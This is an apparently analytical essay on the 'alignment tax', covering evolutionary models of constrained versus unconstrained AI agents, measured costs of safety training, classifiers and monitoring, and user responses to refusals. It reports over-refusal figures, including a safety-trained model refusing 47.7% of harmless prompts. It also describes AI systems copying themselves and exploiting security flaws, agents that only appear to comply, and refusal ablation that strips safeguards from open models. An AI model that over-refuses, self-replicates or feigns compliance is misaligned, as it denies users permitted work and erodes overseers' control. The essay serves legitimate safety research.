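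Strategy-stealing therefore protects Bostrom's music lovers much better than it protects Hendrycks's law-abiding agent. Refusals, filters and approval steps, like obeying the law, limit what an agent may do now. The law-abiding agent can still copy everything its rival does lawfully, so its disadvantage is at most the profit its rival makes from unlawful acts. That disadvantage may be small, but it recurs in every generation.

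### A tax that changes with capability

The tax may also depend on how powerful the technology has become. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures it as the safety spending a technology needs for each dollar spent on making it more capable. Some problems are "once-and-done". Error-correcting codes, for example, solved noisy signals and now require only a little extra transmission. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where new systems keep creating new vulnerabilities. Many are a mixture, with an expensive solution followed by a smaller permanent cost.

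Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise and then fall. A weak technology needs few precautions. A mature one requires spending only on routine safe operation, because the important safety research is done. At some point in between, developers must pay for both research and precautions. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of this peak matters most to whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards.

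A low average tax can conceal a high peak. Suppose developers will accept a tax of up to 10%. If the tax is 5% in each of twenty generations, they keep the safety constraint throughout. If it is 1% in nineteen generations and 81% in one, the average is still 5%, but they all drop the constraint in that one generation, which is when it is most needed. If agents can do irreversible damage in that generation, the low tax in the others does not help.

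The tax after the peak matters more for market share. Cotton-Barratt ranks it last because he is concerned with getting through the dangerous period, but the decline argument covers many generations. A permanent tax can keep lowering constrained agents' share if the resulting shortfall in growth also persists, while a temporary tax lowers it once.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax will peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems at about human level have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time strong superintelligence exists, researchers should know much more about alignment. In between, AI might automate capability research well before safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Safety research could instead be automated first, and AI might help developers coordinate. Cotton-Barratt is not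 very confident in this forecast, but it implies that a low tax on today's agents is weak evidence about the tax on much more capable ones.

Developers may also be able to concentrate the tax on a few tasks. Gooen (2026) calculates in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that making 0.1% of an agent's actions a hundred times as expensive, while leaving the rest unchanged, adds only about 10% to total costs (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099). A company could use a slow, heavily checked agent for changes to a critical database and an ordinary one for everything else.

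This depends on identifying the dangerous actions accurately. If the company sends 1% of actions to the expensive agent because it cannot tell which tenth of them is dangerous, costs almost double. Gooen acknowledges that concentrating safeguards on a few tasks would fail if risk is spread widely across tasks. A low average cost also doesn't help a customer whose work is all critical tasks. That customer pays the hundredfold price on everything and has the strongest reason to switch to an unconstrained agent.

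Developers may not adopt a safeguard even if it works well and has a lower alignment tax. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) distinguishes developers who get the most safety they can for a given sacrifice from those who respond to outside pressure. If regulators or the public demand a less effective measure that is easier to verify, developers may adopt it instead. Lowering the tax helps most when developers choose safeguards for their effect on safety.

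### Trade-offs that research may not remove

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that there will always be dials with "safer but less capable" at one end and "more capable but less safe" at the other. Giving an AI system money, more computers and unrestricted internet access lets it do more but makes its failures more serious. Letting it act on plans that nobody has checked saves time. A system that follows laws and social customs cautiously will sometimes miss an action that would have turned out well. Better research can make these trade-offs less severe, but Byrnes does not expect it to eliminate them.

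He agrees that some precautions pay for themselves. Some testing improves the product because it helps developers understand the model. Suppose a product earns 100 + 8*w* − *w*² million dollars after *w* weeks of testing. It earns $100 million with no testing, a maximum of $116 million after four weeks, and $112 million after six. A developer that tests for six weeks does better than one that doesn't test, but earns $4 million less than a rival that stops after four. AE Studio and Byrnes can therefore both be right. The six weeks as a whole have a negative tax, but the last two have a positive one, and competition pushes developers to cut those two.

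Byrnes would reject a safety proposal outright if no amount of extra time or computing let the safe system match an unsafe one, and the safe system was also too weak to help with advanced safety research. For other proposals, he thinks a lower tax is better, because more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, even with the same enforcement. He expects compliance to depend on a low tax, people's own desire to control their AI, and some form of coordination to make up the rest.

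### Where the predictions differ

If a constraint has a negative tax, developers with no interest in safety should adopt it and keep it even when nobody is checking. People who download a model and can modify it should also leave the constraint in place. If they go to the effort of removing it, the tax is probably positive for them, however well the model compares with a base model. The decline view predicts that constraints will disappear wherever people can drop them.

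The strategy-stealing argument implies that agents with different ultimate aims will behave alike while they compete, and that those with good aims will keep their share of resources. Any losses should fall mainly on agents that follow rules about how they may compete. On the decline view, by contrast, good aims are themselves a disadvantage whenever agents spend resources on them.

If the tax is temporary, s for a given constraint should shrink from one generation to the next, and the constrained share should level off instead of falling towards zero. But Byrnes's dials make a falling s for one constraint harder to interpret. Agents keep gaining new powers, such as spending money or running other agents, and each may need a new constraint. The disadvantage from refusals could nearly disappear while the disadvantage from requiring approval for payments grows, leaving the total unchanged.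 To test whether the tax is temporary, researchers would have to compare each new generation of agents with and without all of its constraints.

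## The view that rewards and penalties decide which agents spread

A constraint can put agents at a lasting disadvantage and still spread if people reward constrained agents, or penalise unconstrained ones, enough to outweigh it. On this view, s depends as much on which agents people pay, repair, shut down or avoid as on the agents themselves. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, work out the conditions for this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Like the decline argument, their model assumes that helping people slows an agent's growth.

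### Rewards and how accurately they land

An aligned agent in the model spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. A self-directed agent spends all its resources financing more copies of itself. A constrained agent counts as aligned in the model if its constraints spare people some harm. When people treat both kinds alike, the aligned agent's fitness is 1 − c times the self-directed agent's, so s equals c.

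The service does not close this gap. If aligned agents prevent so much online fraud that businesses buy 2% more of every kind of agent, constrained fitness rises from 2.85 to 2.907 and unconstrained fitness rises from 3 to 3.06. The ratio is still 0.95 and s is still 0.05. Lo and Zhao prove that benefits shared by all lineages can never favour alignment by themselves, however large they are. A lineage can depend on people completely and still gain nothing over its rivals by helping them, which is a problem for the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them.

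Rewards can close the gap if enough of them go to the right agents. Let B be the size of a reward, as a fraction of an agent's normal earnings, and let q be the targeting accuracy. Aligned agents receive the reward with probability q, and self-directed agents receive it by mistake with probability 1 − q. Relative to a self-directed agent without rewards, the two kinds then grow by

aligned: 1 − c + qB

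self-directed: 1 + (1 − q)B

The aligned agent does at least as well when

rB ≥ c, where r = 2q − 1

and selection then favours full alignment. If c is 0.10 and q is 0.8, r is 0.6 and the reward must reach 0.10 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.167. Both kinds of agent then grow by a factor of 1.033.

Mistakes about which agents to reward mean that the reward must be larger. At 80% accuracy, the reward must be 0.167 to offset a disadvantage of 0.10. The average aligned agent then receives 0.8 × 0.167 = 0.133, which is more than 0.10 because part of it only offsets what its rivals receive by mistake. At 60% accuracy, the reward must be 0.50, and the average aligned agent receives 0.30. At 50%, no reward is large enough.

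The model's assumption that people do no worse than chance may be too generous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* warns that an AI system that pleases its users can confirm unrealistic beliefs and make those users more extreme. If people reward flattery more often than candour, q is below 0.5 for candid agents, and larger rewards increase their disadvantage. With q at 0.4 and B at 0.20, for example, s rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

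### Repair after shared failures

Lo and Zhao also describe how alignment could survive without rewards in normal times. Copies of one model share parameters and often data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. If people restore the aligned copies first, alignment works like insurance, with c as the premium.

Suppose such a failure happens with probability u in each generation, people restore only aligned copies, and no copy can restore itself. Let f be the fraction of a lineage's own copies that are aligned (unlike x, which describes the whole market). Leaving out the growth that all lineages have in common, the lineage grows by a factor of 1 − fc in a normal generation and f in a generation with a failure. Its average logarithmic growth, which determines its size in the long run, is

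u × ln f + (1 − u) × ln(1 − fc)

A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its copies that are aligned, f, equals u ÷ c, where u is the probability of failure and c is the alignment tax. If u exceeds c, it grows fastest when all its copies are aligned (f = 1). For example, with a failure probability of 0.02 and an alignment tax of 0.10, the fastest-growing lineage has 20% aligned copies.

A mixture of aligned and unaligned copies does best, for example, over 50 generations with one failure. A lineage with no aligned copies disappears in the failure. One with only aligned copies survives the failure intact, but 49 normal generations at a factor of 0.9 reduce it to 0.0057 of the common growth. A lineage with 20% aligned copies loses four fifths of its copies in the failure but falls behind the common growth by only 2% in each normal generation, so it ends at 0.074, about thirteen times as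 large as the fully aligned lineage.

The ratio u ÷ c is an upper limit for alignment that relies on repair alone. Mistakes lower it because self-directed copies sometimes get the insurance without paying the premium:

| Targeting accuracy, q | Reward needed for full alignment (c = 0.10) | Aligned share from repair alone (c = 0.10, u = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
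| 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

Repair needs much more accurate targeting than rewards do. In this example, repair sustains no alignment when accuracy is below about 86%, while a large enough reward can bring about full alignment even at 80% accuracy.

Autonomy also weakens the repair mechanism. With perfect targeting, the aligned share reaches zero once a lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies on its own as people would restore for it. A lineage could reach that level by putting resources into its own backups. If people restore one copy for every aligned copy, each unit of resources spent on alignment secures ten restored copies (1 ÷ 0.10). If a unit spent on backups secures eleven, selection replaces alignment with backups entirely.

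Growth in the number of agents can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose self-repair is 5% as effective as human repair, so the favoured aligned share is 15%. If the number of copies grows fivefold but the number of engineers doesn't change, each copy gets a fifth as much human help. Self-repair is then 25% as effective as human repair, and the favoured share falls to zero. This applies to work that engineers must do for each copy, but not to a software patch that repairs every copy at once.

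Some evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming less dependent on people in this sense. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws in other computers to do so. Self-copying protects against a shutdown or a hardware failure, but not against a fault in the model itself, which every copy inherits. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls. The ratio of self-repair to human repair would be a useful criterion, although it is hard to measure before a serious failure.

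The repair mechanism has a further weakness when applied to safety training. It requires some copies in a lineage to be aligned and others not to be, but a refusal trained into a model is present in every copy. Lo and Zhao show in an appendix that when all copies act together, selection favours either full alignment or none. By their formula, with u at 0.02, c at 0.10 and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment only if self-repair is less than about 0.6% as effective as human repair, compared with the 20% limit for independent copies. Preferential repair is therefore more plausible for constraints that businesses set separately for each copy, such as approval steps, than for trained refusals.

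Nobody knows the value of u, since there is no record of failures that disabled every copy of a lineage until people restored it. Lo and Zhao instead drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they call illustrative. In their model, self-directed agents harm people, so the human population shrinks unless a minimum share of behaviour is aligned. With repair alone and no self-repair, selection favoured at least that share in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward of 0.20 raised the figure to 36.4%. These results suggest that rewards in normal times matter more than help after rare disasters, but the percentages are not probabilities of survival.

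### When the rewards change or stop

Suppose people use their control over deployment to make aligned agents common, and then stop treating aligned and self-directed agents differently. Lo and Zhao calculate that if full alignment reduces an agent's relative rate of spread by 5% per AI generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed agents falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its original value over 50 AI generations, which they count as one human generation. A 90% share, which is a ratio of 9 to 1, would fall to about 41%. At six months per AI generation, this takes 25 years.

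The decline is slower if people continue to favour aligned agents somewhat. In simulations where preferential repair continued after the controls ended, the average aligned share was still at least 87% over the first 50 generations. It was falling towards values between 20% and 48%, but took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to them, depending on the case. A high share of aligned agents decades after a policy ends is therefore weak evidence that the share will stay high. Agents that learn could change faster, since *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that lineages which improve through learning or direct their own changes can adapt more quickly than lineages under selection alone.

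A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), describes a hypothetical agent that must either complete a task, such as sharing a document, or follow a rule that forbids it. People reward completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Every copy faces the same conditions, and a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no successors.

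Each copy does best by always completing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time people reward following the rule instead, on average in the fifth generation. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After 100 generations, it would typically be about 85 times as large as a lineage with a 90/10 split.

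Occasional enforcement can therefore keep some rule-following in a lineage even when breaking the rule is usually an advantage, but only if the penalty is very severe. If copies that break the rule when it is enforced keep 10% of their successors, the best share of rule-followers falls from 20% to 11%. If they keep 20%, it falls to zero.

The penalty also has to hit all copies at once. If all copies face the same conditions in only half of the generations, and each faces its own conditions in the rest, the best share of rule-followers is about 12%. If they face the same conditions in one generation in ten, the best share is 3%. Separate complaints from individual customers therefore do much less to sustain rule-following than one platform's ban on every agent that breaks a rule.

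Training can also undo behaviour that people have rewarded. When an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete, selection favours agents that always complete it. Brennan and colleagues tested a related effect in small neural networks, which learned first from simulated human rewards and then from rewards for task completion alone. They tested the networks in situations where the human rewards had never favoured the task. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule it had learned from the human rewards 12% of the time after about 21 task-only examples of each situation. Two similar networks that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such examples.

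These networks are far simpler than language models, and Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way. Their agent also has only two choices, so it can't ask for clarification or refer the decision to a person. And it will learn bad conduct as readily as good if people reward it.

Lo and Zhao's model has similar limits. It defines alignment by agents' behavior rather than their goals, and it leaves out most of what companies do between a customer's choice and the next model. The direction of the results is more useful than the thresholds.

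### Flat penalties and penalties that grow

The size of a penalty may also depend on how common constrained agents are. Let the advantage of constrained agents be their fitness divided by that of unconstrained agents, minus 1. This equals −s, which is −c without any human response.

A flat penalty on unconstrained agents lowers their advantage, s, by the same amount whatever their share. If the alignment tax is 0.05 and the penalty is worth 0.03, s falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and constrained agents take about 109 generations to fall from 90% to 50%, instead of 43. A penalty smaller than the alignment tax therefore only delays the decline. A penalty of 0.08 would make s −0.03, and constrained agents would spread even if they started out rare.

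Other penalties grow as constrained agents spread. Suppose constrained agents refuse to trade with unconstrained ones, and an unconstrained agent that every partner refused would lose a fraction k of its fitness. If agents meet at random, a fraction x of its partners are constrained, so it loses kx. The advantage of constrained agents is then approximately

−c + kx

which is zero at x = c ÷ k. With a cost of 0.05 and a k of 0.10, this tipping point is at 50%. Above it constrained agents spread, and below it they decline.

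| Constrained share, x | Advantage with a flat penalty of 0.03 | Advantage with a penalty of 0.10x |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 30% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 90% | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Two markets with the same agents and the same penalty can therefore have opposite outcomes. Constrained agents reach 90% in about 75 generations if they start at 60%, but fall to 10% in about the same time if they start at 40%. The two markets would look similar early on, since the advantage is only 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other. If k is smaller than c, there is no tipping point and constrained agents decline from any starting share.

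A temporary measure can have a permanent effect in such a market. Suppose constrained agents start at 40% and a government adds a flat penalty of 0.03. Their advantage becomes +0.02, and their share passes 50% after about 17 generations. The government can then drop the penalty, because the refusals of other agents are enough to keep the share rising. In Lo and Zhao's erosion example, the gains disappeared after the controls ended because nothing else favoured aligned agents.

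The tipping point also depends on how accurately agents identify each other. If they are correct with probability q, an unconstrained agent loses qkx and a constrained agent loses (1 − q)kx to mistaken penalties. The net benefit of being constrained is rkx, with r = 2q − 1 as before, and the tipping point moves to c ÷ (rk). At 80% accuracy it rises from 50% to 83%. At 75% it reaches 100%, so constrained agents decline even when nearly every other agent is constrained. In this formula, heavier penalties can make up for poor accuracy, but Lo and Zhao find that very heavy penalties can favour agents that only appear to comply. They also find a tipping point among the people who give the rewards, because each of them may leave the work of telling agents apart to others.

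## How much safety training and safeguards cost in capability and computing

The calculations so far have used invented alignment taxes, often 5% or 10%. Researchers have measured some real ones, mostly on small models that anyone can download. Safety training has lowered scores on general tests by more than six points or appeared to raise them by almost four, depending on the model, the tests and the baseline.

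### Capability lost in safety training

In 2021 tests by Askell and colleagues, the mildest method, a prompt, somewhat reduced small models' programming skill but helped the largest models. Training changes the model itself and can do more damage. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback in 2022, it mixed in some text-prediction training like the model's original training, which helps a model keep its general skills. According to Sun and colleagues, such replay can reduce the losses, but it uses more computing and the developer has to find the right mixture.

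Sun and colleagues measured how much capability two models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), lost in safety training. They trained each on 10,000 safety examples, first as answers to imitate and then as pairs of better and worse answers. Qwen's score on StrongReject, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, rose from 45 to 96, but its average on six general tests fell from 56.9 to 51.8, an alignment tax of 5.1 points. Llama's average fell by 6.3 points.

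The loss varied widely between benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by about two points or less. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, Qwen dropped from 64 to 52 and Llama from 67 to 43. An agent that carries out long tasks depends heavily on following instructions, so its alignment tax could be well above the average.

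Their repair changes the training steps, each of which moves the model's parameters in a direction that improves safety. The method uses a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions matter to general skills, then removes the part of each step that lies in those directions. Suppose a step would move two parameters by (3, 4), and general skills depend only on the first. The method changes the step to (0, 4), which still improves safety but leaves the first parameter unchanged.

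With this repair, the tax fell to 1.9 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. Both models still scored above 94 on StrongReject, though Llama fell from 59 to 46 on another safety test. In a timing comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the repair, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. Both models had already received some safety training from their makers, so these figures reflect only the additional safety training.

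*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are often at least as vulnerable to safety failures as their predecessors. Developers can add safety training afterwards, but *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on examples that included safety reasoning, but it also lowered accuracy more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the loss, such as using shorter reasoning in the safety examples or freezing the parameters that matter most to reasoning.

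Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SAVeR²*, 2026) applied a similar projection to reasoning models and concluded that it effectively eliminates the tax. The average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The MMLU score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

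Much of the loss in usefulness came from refusals rather than reduced capability. On three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 4.7% and the safety-trained version refused 47.7%. Further training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The 7-billion-parameter model that kept nearly all its capability appears to be the version that refused 47.7%, since their safety scores are identical. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as lost reasoning performance only, so a model that refused half of all harmless chemistry questions could still have a tax of zero.

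Some of these differences are also too small to interpret. One of the five tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that score and 0.7 to the average, which is almost half of the smallest model's gain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A one-point difference in a single experiment is weak evidence of a tax or a bonus.

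Developers can also begin alignment work during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without synthetic text in which AI systems behave well. The added text made up about 1% of the training data, and all the models then had the same later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added text chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained without it. It averaged 45% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the other model.

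Adding the text only near the end of training lowered scores by 2 points on average, although MMLU fell by 6. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Tice and colleagues did not have enough computing to repeat the runs with different random starting points, so they don't know how much of the loss was due to chance.

### Why the comparison model matters

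Each of these figures is a difference between two models. If the comparison model already has some safety training, the difference understates the tax because that model already bears part of it. As with RLHF, the relevant comparison for selection is with a helpful-only model, but developers seldom let outsiders use these models, and some may still contain traces of safety training.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore made their own comparison models from four open-weight models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, and the researchers removed that direction from the parameters without retraining, a technique called ablation. The original safety-trained models scored higher than the ablated versions on general tests in all four cases. The difference was 0.4 points for Llama 3.3 and 3.8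 points for Gemma 3.

This apparent negative tax more likely reflects damage to the models from ablation. Ablation also worked much better on some models than on others. On harmful English prompts, the ablated Gemma gave unsafe answers 84% of the time, and the ablated Llama only 30%. Comparing Llama with its ablated version therefore measures only part of the effect of its safety training.

The right comparison depends on who is choosing. Someone who downloads Gemma and considers ablating it has to accept the damage to its capabilities, so for that person the safety-trained version may be the more capable one. A rival developer can avoid that damage by leaving out the safety training. The same constraint can therefore have a negative tax for the downloader and a positive tax for the developer.

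To check their method, Yoon and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models from a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters. Both learned from the same 60,000 general examples. One then learned from 20,000 more general examples, and the other from 20,000 safety examples in English. A separate AI model judged their answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A result of 50% would mean safety training made no difference. In English, the judge preferred the model without safety training 57.9% of the time, so safety training made the answers worse. In four other languages, the judge preferred that model an average of 41.6% of the time, which means the safety-trained model usually gave the better answer.

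The loss in capability also varied by language among the released models. The ablated Gemma won 17.5% of comparisons in English but about 37% in five other languages. This gap was 11 points for Qwen2.5 and less than one point for Llama. The gap was reversed for Qwen3, whose safeguards often failed to activate outside English.

On ordinary prompts that don't sound dangerous, the gap shrank to 6 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Refusals explained only part of the difference. When both versions answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how much usable information each gave. A developer that tests only in English, or counts only refusals, could miss much of what its customers lose.

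### The running cost of filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter reads the user's message and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Together they added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

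Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, list an overhead of 3.5% for Anthropic's newer system. This is a percentage of the previous system's overhead, not of the computing needed to answer requests, and they give no absolute figure. If the previous system added 23.7%, the new one would add about 0.8% (0.237 × 0.035 = 0.0083). This estimate is rough because the older system in their comparison protected a different model and was not necessarily the one that Sharma and colleagues measured.

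Most of the saving in computing comes from running the larger filter less often. A simple detector called a linear probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger filter. The probe needs little computing because it reads internal activity that the protected model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

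In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The older system refused only 0.073% in the same comparison, so not all of the improvement on 0.38% came from the new design. An intermediate version refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

Even low refusal rates can add up for agents. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, 4.9% of tasks with 100 exchanges would have at least one. At a 0.38% chance, that figure would be 32%. Real refusals probably cluster in a few subjects, so most customers would rarely see one, while a chemical company might see many. These filters cover only one group of dangers. A developer that added ten filters, each with an overhead of 0.8%, would have a total overhead of about 8%, unless the filters could share the same probe and second filter.

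### Monitoring, approval and testing

A monitor that follows everything an agent does can use the same two-stage design. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much computing as the agent, and 5% of the work goes to a second model that uses as much computing as the agent. Monitoring then adds about 6% to the computing needed to run the agent. If the second model read everything, the computing needed would double.

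Human approval, by contrast, does not become cheaper when computing does. In an invented example, a task costs $2 in computing, and a three-minute review by someone who earns $40 an hour also costs $2. Reviewing one task in twenty adds an average of 10 cents per task, a tax of 5%. If the computing price later falls to 20 cents, the same review policy becomes a tax of 50%. To keep the tax at 5%, the company would have to review only one task in 200. An unchanged safeguard can therefore become a greater competitive disadvantage as agents become cheaper to run.

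Testing before release is mostly a fixed cost. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for weaknesses in its first classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a serious one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the 2026 system. At an assumed $100 an hour, 4,720 hours would cost about $470,000. That is about a twentieth of a cent per task over a billion tasks, but a small developer with a million tasks would pay 47 cents per task. The estimate covers only one safeguard and excludes the cost of a delayed launch.

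### Which costs could compound

| Cost | Date | Compared with | Estimate | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training, 7 and 8 billion parameters (Sun and colleagues) | 2026 | The same models before the extra training | Loss of 5.1 and 6.3 points; 1.9 and 1.4 with the repair | Each new model |
| Safety training of reasoning models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (*SAVeR²*) | 2026 | The same models before safety training | From a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5, with many more refusals | Each new model |
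| Added pretraining text, 6.9 billion parameters (Tice and colleagues) | 2026 | A model without the added text | Loss of 2 to 4 points | Each new model |
| Safety examples in English, 8 billion parameters (Yoon and colleagues) | 2026 | A matched model without them | Judge prefers the matched model 57.9% of the time on sensitive-sounding English questions | Each new model |
| First weapons filters (Sharma and colleagues) | 2025 | Claude without filters | 23.7% more computing; 0.38 points more refusals | Every task |
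| Newer weapons filters (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2026 | The previous filters | 3.5% of their overhead, or very roughly 0.8% more computing; 0.05% of requests refused | Every task |
| Human testing of the weapons filters | 2025 and 2026 | No such testing | About 4,720 and 1,736 hours | Each new system |

Running costs are the clearest candidates for selection because they reduce the profit on every task. In the earlier example of developers who buy computing with their own profits, an overhead of 23.7% would produce an s of about 0.24, and an overhead of 0.8% would produce an s of about 0.01. Anthropic's engineers may have removed most of this disadvantage in about a year. The disadvantage from requiring human approval could grow if the price of computing keeps falling.

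Lost capability could also compound if each new model starts with a similar handicap. The repairs suggest that developers can avoid much of the loss on benchmarks, but over-refusal is harder to remove. Testing costs matter mainly to small developers, or to any developer if testing delays the launch of every model generation.

None of these studies compares a frontier agent, with all its safeguards, to a helpful-only version of the same agent on long tasks. Most of the models tested have fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the largest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from early 2025. Outsiders cannot ablate a closed model, as Yoon and colleagues point out, but its developer could make the comparison. Anthropic has helpful-only models, which it used to generate training examples for its first classifiers. A useful test would record completed tasks, price, time and refusals for both versions, and be repeated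 for each new generation of models. The existing studies used different models, tests and baselines, so they cannot show whether the total tax is rising or falling.

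## How users respond when a model refuses

Refusals reduce demand for an agent, whereas filters and monitors make it more expensive to run. The lost demand is roughly the share of requests the agent refuses, multiplied by the use it loses with each refusal. Researchers often measure how frequently models refuse, but seldom measure what users do afterwards.

### Refusals in side-by-side comparisons

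On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly labelled about 88% of the answers held back for testing. A refusal counted as ethical if the model declined for reasons of safety, law or propriety, even if it also cited its own limits. It counted as technical if the model cited only its limits, such as having no access to the current gold price.

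In comparisons between two models' responses, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16%, and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Users seem to mind more when a model won't help than when it can't. But answers that raised an ethical concern and still did the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, so most of the penalty for ethical refusals probably comes from the missing help rather than the mention of ethics.

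The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive prompts. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, and 7% when it did not. They won 15% on prompts about illegal activity and 17% on hate speech, although the hate speech group included only 41 refusals. Pasch suggests that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it. Another possible explanation is that both models often refused these prompts, so voters had no real answer to prefer. Ties made up 51% of results for refusals about illegal activity, compared with 38% for refusals of unflagged prompts. Under either explanation, a developer loses less by refusing prompts that its competitors also refuse.

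The moderation tool had flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of the rest were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Much of the penalty therefore fell on refusals that probably protected nobody, and developers could avoid that part of the penalty by making refusals more accurate.

These votes probably exaggerate the effect of refusals on sales. A voter sees the rival's answer on the same screen and can easily choose it, while a paying customer usually sees only the refusal and has to make some effort to find out whether another product would have helped.

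### Whether people continue the conversation

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users in real conversations continued after a model refused. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so a simple comparison of refused and answered prompts would be misleading. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for differences between the prompts.

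The method relies on the randomness in how language models choose their words, which means that a model may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. In one case, ten conversations began with exactly the same request for an episode of a cartoon series in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Chance decided which users got the refusals, much as it would in an experiment. Kireyev used this variation as follows:

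1. Take two public collections of conversations, and keep those whose opening prompt has at least a slight risk score from a moderation tool.
2. Have an AI judge mark whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and record whether the user sent another message.
3. Convert each opening prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar prompts have similar numbers. Use these and the risk score to estimate how likely the model was to refuse, and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal or an answer.
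4. Compare the refused conversations with the answered ones, giving more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse.

The data covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and user group, and 13 of those combinations gave precise estimates. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version, and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the data (April 2025), it was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

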